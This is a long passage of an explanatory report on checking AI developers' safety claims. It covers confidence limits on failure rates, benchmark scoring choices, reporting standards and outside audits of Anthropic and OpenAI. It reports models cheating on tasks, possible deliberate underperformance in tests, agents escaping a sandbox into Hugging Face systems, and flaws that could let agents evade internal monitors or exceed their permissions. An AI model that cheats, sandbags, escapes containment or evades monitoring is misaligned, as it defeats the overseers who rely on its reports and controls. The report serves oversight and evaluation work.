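| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. A reader can conclude that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1% only if she considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test. If she already had good reason to think the filter was strong, she can be more confident than that.

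One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit only from 0.10% to about 0.16%. Readers who understand this have no reason to punish a developer heavily for admitting one failure, and they might find the report more believable because of it.

The limit matters more when each failure does more harm. A company can tolerate 10,000 rude answers, but 10,000 usable answers about how to make a pathogen spread more easily would be a disaster.

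### Test prompts and the effort behind them

The rule of three requires that the trials be independent and that they resemble the uses the claim is about, and neither condition is easy to meet. Suppose the tester ran the 3,000 trials by sending 100 prompts 30 times each. If repeating a prompt nearly always gives the same result, the test amounts to about 100 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses.

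Attackers also revise their prompts based on how the model responds. Even if they learned nothing from each attempt, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would give someone who made 1,000 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once an attack works, other people can copy it. A test that uses only prompts the developer's staff thought of therefore can't establish an upper limit on how often a determined outsider will succeed.

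A test can also overstate how often a system fails in ordinary use, and probably will if experts spend weeks writing the most hostile prompts they can. A customer with well-behaved employees may then see fewer failures than the published rate, but she can judge this only if the developer explains where the prompts came from.

Weak elicitation does more damage, because running more trials doesn't fix it. Imagine a regulator who thinks a model is 50% likely to have a dangerous skill. The tester's prompts and tools would miss the skill completely 40% of the time, and would otherwise be sure to reveal it. If the test finds nothing, her probability that the model has the skill should fall to

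(0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.50) ≈ 0.29

The probability that the model has the skill stays at 29% whether the tester ran the model 300 times or 300,000 times, because every run had the same weakness. If a second team using different methods also had a 40% chance of missing the skill, for unrelated reasons, and also found nothing, the probability would fall to about 14%. A model that deliberately underperforms would make both teams' results less reliable.

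### One model, several true scores

A developer can use an accurate score to mislead readers who don't know how the tester got it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments in which the player must work out what to do without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session.

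Both scores are real, but they have different uses. The first is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness would exaggerate its lead by 37 points. The second is a better guide to what Astra can do with good tools, which matters to a customer who plans to use them. It also shows that a low score is weak evidence of the most a model can do. If the foundation had published only the 62.7%, a reader might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond Astra.

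Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, though the model and the tasks were the same.

A customer who wants the work done properly should prefer the 11.3-hour figure, since a task that the model cheated on isn't finished. A regulator might not want to dismiss the cheating, because finding a way around a restriction takes skill, and that skill may worry her. If a company quoted one of the three figures without the scoring rule, readers would have a real measurement but couldn't interpret it.

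### How many published claims an outsider could check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury), a paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-field reproducibility rubric to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it.

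Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and the sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the claims were chosen at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 31%. The rubric was also made for this study, and another reasonable rubric might be stricter or more lenient.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated how well 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment were supported, using a three-point scale aligned with the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. The paper rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the remaining 42% or so in between. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

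Mahule estimates that between 33.5% and 42.8% of claims are well supported. This range accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that another rater might have judged the claims differently.

The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things, so they don't show that Hugging Face cards are better than the documents of leading developers. Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could check a claim, while Mahule assessed how well the evidence supported it. A developer might describe a careful internal study that supports its claim but that nobody outside can repeat. Another might report a score with no supporting detail for a model that anyone can download and test. The two papers also sampled different kinds of publisher, and a middle grade on a three-point scale has no obvious equivalent in a count of directly verifiable claims. Neither percentage is the share of claims that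 are true, and a claim may be easy or impossible to check regardless of whether it is true.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, and none adequately reported how far test questions overlapped with training data. A company can score high on the index without anyone having confirmed what it disclosed.

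In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders had given 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had given none.

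Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't adjust for the number of questions in a test. Developers were rarely the only source of results on safety benchmarks. This can still be consistent with Mahule's finding that safety claims have the weakest support, because a model card can make many safety claims that no benchmark covers.

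Some of the gaps are in the database rather than in what developers published. Reuel and colleagues report that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation, about three fields out of 28. But they draw much of this from automatically generated cards, and two-thirds of the benchmarks had no matching card. The finding about repeated tests is stronger because it concerns only a few basic fields.

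### What a report should contain

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. Most proposals for better reporting deal with what the developer tested. Evaluation Cards combine existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs, and flag what is missing under four headings.

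| What the reader wants to know | What the card looks for | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone else repeat the test? | The temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of its answers; for agents, also the harness, the test plan and its limits | Whether a repeat would match exactly, since hardware and random seeds are not included |
| Is there enough context to interpret the score? | 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations | Whether the test was rigorous |
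| Who reported the result? | Whether it came from the developer, an outsider or both together, plus known risks of the benchmark | Whether the reporter described that relationship honestly |
| Can it be compared with other results? | Differences in setup, and gaps in score of more than 5% | Whether a gap is due to chance |

The cards also show which part of the benchmark produced each score. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, for example, refers to accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. Each record comes in a technical version and a plain-language version, where a regulator might read that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. The cards don't give grades, and the only consequence for developers who leave a field empty is that readers can see the gap.

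The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the cards, also asks developers to disclose how much the model may reason, how the harness handles context, which harness version and test set they used, and how many attempts the model gets. The item on context handling would have alerted readers to the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. METR's three figures depend on the scoring rule, which belongs among the 28 fields.

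STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is more demanding but narrower. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has six parts:

- **Relevance to the threat.** The developer explains which danger the test measures, gives an example question, and states what score would be a cause for concern.
- **Construction and scoring.** It reports how many questions there were, who wrote the answer key and how graders applied it.
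- **Elicitation.** It identifies the version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to get the best performance.
- **Model performance.** It gives the range of results and the number of runs as well as the average.
- **Baseline.** It compares the model with people, describing their expertise and how hard they tried, or explains why it has no such comparison.
- **Interpretation.** It explains how the results led to its conclusion, what evidence would have changed that conclusion and whether its own staff disagreed.

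Someone reading OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol is below High would most want the third and sixth parts, which show how hard the testers tried and how close the decision was.

A developer could complete every one of these fields and still draw an unjustified conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators should require developers to list the assumptions that connect a test result to a claim of safety, and to defend each one. They identify three for a model that already exists:

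- The testers have thought of every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task it stands for.
- The testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

The second assumption is that a model would need the knowledge being tested to help with a real biological attack. Testers cannot ask a model to carry out such an attack, so they use a harmless substitute, such as questions about laboratory methods. If the model could help in some other way, such as by guiding a novice step by step through a published procedure, the regulator would learn very little from a low score.

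Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions behind their tests when the danger is a person misusing the model, because experts can anticipate much of what a person would try. Justifying them might require giving testers more access than any customer gets, including access to a version of the model without safety training. For a model that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that testers drew out its full abilities.

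Claims about models that don't exist yet need further assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for early warning signs, meaning lesser skills they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the lesser skill appears first, and early enough for someone to test for it and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the justifications, and they argue that regulators could halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe some of the assumptions can't be justified at present, a strict regulator would have to stop much of the work on advanced AI. A regulator unwilling to do that could still use the list to limit what developers claim. Barnett and Thiergart say that without the justifications, nobody should infer anything about a model beyond the specific tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses part of the idea in a template that requires auditors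 to state their assumptions, limitations and reasons, along with six features of how they carried out the audit.

### A vague claim made checkable

Suppose a developer writes, "Our model reliably refuses dangerous biology requests." A reader can't test this, because the developer hasn't said which version it means, what counts as dangerous, or how often is "reliably". With invented figures, a checkable version might read:

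> On November 3, an outside laboratory tested version 4.1 of our model, with the filters customers get, on 3,000 requests for help with dangerous biology. The laboratory drew the requests at random from a pool of 20,000 that biologists had written and we had never seen. Each was a single message in English, and the model answered each one once at its default settings. Two biologists counted an answer as a failure if it contained any step on a list the laboratory had filed with the regulator before the test. They found two failures, a rate of 0.07%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.21%. The laboratory ran the test once and has reported every result.

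The last sentence rules out hidden runs, and the regulator can check it with the laboratory. Another team could also test the claim by sending the same version 3,000 new requests from the pool. Finding 12 or more failures would be evidence against the claim, because that many would turn up less than 3% of the time even if the true rate were as high as 0.21%.

The new claim is much weaker than the old one. It doesn't cover long conversations, other languages or an attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal. It also depends on the biologists' requests being similar to those that dangerous people would send, an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart would want the developer to defend. It applies only to version 4.1 with the filters as they were on November 3. If the developer changes either, somebody has to run the test again.

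## Outside audits of AI developers: access, findings and redactions

Outside evaluators can check only what a developer lets them see, and until recently that was rarely much more than a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that third parties have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few evaluators work inside the company. In exchange, the evaluators have usually accepted limits on what they may publish, so the public increasingly gets conclusions from people who have seen the evidence but can't share it.

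### What each level of access lets an evaluator confirm

| Access | What an evaluator can confirm | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the released system responds to the evaluator's own tests | How the company trained and uses the model, and whether it could do more without safeguards |
| Special versions of the model, such as early copies or copies without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | That the copy matches the model the company will release or use |
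| Documents and staff | Whether a written argument fits the evidence behind it | That the documents are complete and the staff candid |
| Employee-like access | Whether monitoring and security work on the live systems | Whatever the developer withheld or the evaluator had no time to examine |

Suppose a developer claims that it would notice if one of its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) tried to get around its restrictions. The direct test, which has to be done from inside the company, is to act like a misbehaving agent and see whether the monitors raise an alarm. A description of the monitoring system would also help, but questioning the public chatbot can't settle the claim.

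Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for one in which outside evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators can ask engineers in person about surprising results, and sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building. The developer has to spare staff time for them, may dislike their findings, and risks losing trade secrets that they come across by accident.

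An auditor with deep access of one kind may lack access of another. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, it saw internal training data that no customer sees. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. In January 2026 they called this the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks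 across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At these levels, auditors would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could also be sure the company had not deceived them about anything that mattered to the result. Readers could then trust a favorable finding much more, because the chance that a developer has fooled the auditor weakens such a finding, just as a certifier's possible leniency does.

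Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, further reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors should also state the conditions under which a finding holds, so that it lapses when those conditions no longer apply.

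### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and asked METR to review it. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, written answers to its questions, interviews with key employees, and an unredacted draft of an internal review of the report's argument by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. In its October summary, METR (2025) noted that Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions during the process. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, and METR warned that this kind of review would not hold up against a developer that tried to game it.

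METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and saw unredacted copies of both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 text, and a second review with the same title covers the March 3 revision. METR thought the March version generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. It expected the public version to match the March text in content, but it directed readers to its review of the February text because that was the version Anthropic had first submitted (METR, 2026).

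METR's second review shows how good the report was after an outsider had gone over it. Because METR also published the first review, readers have some idea of how far to trust the documents that Anthropic publishes without an outside reviewer.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed the report in May 2026 and agreed with that conclusion, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Much of its criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer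 as a "no". This matters in a small survey, because if nine people say that a model can't do their job and a tenth doesn't answer, the tenth may have seen the model do it.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic, in its argument, had considered what would happen if AI fully automated its research but had overlooked the danger that AI might speed up research considerably before then.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. It had also tested the model itself, and in the months since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. A reader who saw only the headline "METR agrees" might have concluded that Anthropic's argument was sound, but METR had confirmed only that the conclusion was probably true despite an unsound argument. This matters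 for the next model because Anthropic might use the same argument again when the conclusion is no longer true.

Once again METR published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's planned changes to the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the public report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A company can therefore keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, by publishing a summary without the data.

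Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of one section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. A veto does little to undermine a review that is published uncut, but when no review appears, readers can't tell whether the developer blocked one or never asked for one.

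### Three embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such findings are strong evidence because Anthropic's engineers can reproduce them. It is much harder to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain, because one person tested only part of the system for three weeks.

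In a more serious event in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit AI safety group, investigate how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

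The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their August report, they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Because they disclosed this, readers can put more weight on what the investigators checked themselves. But the same problem will arise whenever AI systems produce evidence faster than auditors can read it.

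METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a separate pilot from July 21 to August 11, and published a summary on October 22. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and required them to use its devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

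OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of that summary, like the audience in Dye's model, can't tell whether anything is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future assessments.

### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

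The two companies have since set out more permanent arrangements. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers for outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In the lowest tier, evaluators such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval. METR may also publish without approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information.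 Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
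- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.

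Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's published terms for its work with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

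That last right matters because readers who learn of a refusal know that OpenAI was asked about something specific, so they can rule out one innocent explanation for its silence, that it had nothing to disclose. OpenAI can still cite confidentiality, but it has to do so openly.

| Assessment | What the developer may block or remove | What the evaluator may disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 20 review of a section of Anthropic's risk report | The whole review or any part of it | METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed nothing |
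| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Everything beyond a broad summary, plus sensitive information in the summary | Nothing independently |
| METR's November 5 report on the speed of Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR in Anthropic's top tier | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | The nature of each removal, and whether METR thinks it justified |
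| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | How removals affect the conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them |

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Payment is a smaller problem, at least with METR, which takes no money for its risk assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have, however, given it access to models and free use of them. The Gujarat auditors had to worry about losing their fees, whereas METR could lose the access it needs to do this work.

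Charnock and colleagues suggest terms that would reduce this dependence. They want embedded assessments to be continuous and to cover, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls restrict them, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions. If the developer ignored a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board and eventually, in the worst cases, to a government body.

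Anthropic's terms for METR come close to the proposal on access and redaction. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets it on reporting the effect of redactions, but the agreement ends after four months and gives OpenAI much more say over whom the evaluators meet.

### Objections and replies

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks that the November agreements fall short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's list of approved contacts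 approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

Restrictions on an evaluator's conversations with employees do more harm than they might appear to, because an evaluator can request only the documents it knows or suspects exist, and employees are the people most likely to mention a test that nobody wrote up. If management will hear about these conversations, employees with bad news have the most reason to avoid them.

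Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and has given each assessor different terms. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Brundage and colleagues had recommended standard terms of engagement so that companies couldn't shop for favorable auditors. A developer that negotiates separately with each assessor can also learn which one asks for the least.

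OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to approve conversations, since Anthropic announced a month earlier that it was encouraging its staff to talk to METR freely.

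Another objection to Anthropic's arrangement is that six people are too few. Anthropic had compared its approach to bank regulators keeping permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that a team of six would use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents, though he still preferred having the arrangement to not having it. John Strand, another security specialist in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

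Krell's point limits what readers could conclude from a clean METR report. The team will run out of time long before it has examined all the material, so readers need to know which areas it examined and which it didn't reach.

### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most important outside report so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the new embedded evaluators and was separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

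Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort on the review at about two and a half full-time people. METR examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for, but ruled out particularly sensitive topics in the interviews and withheld relevant data in a few cases. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

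METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team didn't fully agree, and Brinsa notes that the conclusion represents the view of most members.

The main public evidence is a measurement based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.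 Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR's included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider who followed only public launches couldn't have made this measurement.

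METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right and the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered casually and because a company doesn't speed up in proportion to its individual employees. For example, if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12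 of the old time, which is a speedup of about 1.8 times.

METR found no sign of an obstacle that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information, so it wasn't confident in this finding.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers this and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

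Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish publicly accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He said Anthropic would keep weighing the arguments and would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

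The reason is plausible, because a list of the methods that had doubled a company's pace would interest its competitors. It is less convincing for results that reveal no method, such as a growth rate on its own. Readers can't tell how many of the redactions covered results like that. Under METR's current terms in Anthropic's top tier, it could at least state whether it thought each redaction was justified.

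Earlier redactions had mattered much less. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions in METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which included some long extracts of the model's reasoning, did not affect the evaluation's conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where marked in the text. Readers therefore learn very little from knowing that material was redacted unless the evaluator also says whether it mattered.

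Anthropic's August risk report contains another example. Anthropic had asked Claude to review the company's risk assessment, and it published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude criticized the company for fully redacting one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when an abstract description might have been possible. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but without the review the public wouldn't have known how much the redacted incident mattered.

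### The August statement and the private estimate

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research, as Brinsa describes. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought that figure more likely too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

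In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the November report. She thought Anthropic had by then passed the point that its own policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

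If Brinsa's account is right, the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but hid the uncertainty. Even if an estimate just under 2 is somewhat more likely to be too high than too low, there is still a substantial chance, perhaps one in three, that the true figure is above 2. A reader of "not yet" would have put that chance near zero. Grossman's apple buyer would have judged better, reasoning that a company with a figure of 1.3 and a wish to reassure people would have published it, so a company that would say only "less than 2" probably had a figure close to 2.

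### What a reader can conclude from a verdict without its evidence

METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". That judgment is still informative because METR had seen the missing evidence, took no payment and was free to publish a conclusion that Anthropic disliked. The redactions could make the visible evidence lopsided, but METR based its verdict on both the visible and the missing evidence.

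A reader can even work backward from a verdict to the strength of the hidden evidence, if she knows what the evaluator believed at the start. Take invented numbers. An evaluator thought it 30% likely that a company's pace had doubled, and after seeing everything it thinks so with 80% confidence. Its odds have gone from 3 to 7 up to 4 to 1. If the published evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, the hidden evidence must account for the rest:

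4 / (3/7 × 2) ≈ 4.7

A sceptical reader who started at 10% can now multiply her own odds by both ratios, which takes her to about 51%. But if the evaluator had started at 60%, hidden evidence with a ratio of only 1.3 would have produced the same verdict, and the reader should end at about 23%.

| Evaluator's belief before | Evaluator's belief after | Implied strength of the hidden evidence | Where a reader who began at 10% should end |
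|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 4.7 | 51% |
| 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 23% |

Evaluators who can't publish their evidence should therefore publish what they expected before seeing it, since that reveals no confidential information. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This suggests that the evidence they saw was fairly strong, although METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

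The calculation is right only if the evaluator weighed the hidden evidence correctly, which nobody outside can test. By comparing the summary with the survey answers, METR found in its May review that Anthropic had counted a blank answer as a "no". Nobody without the redacted data can look for a similar mistake in METR's November report. Readers also can't tell whether the hidden evidence overlaps with something they already knew, in which case they would be counting it twice.

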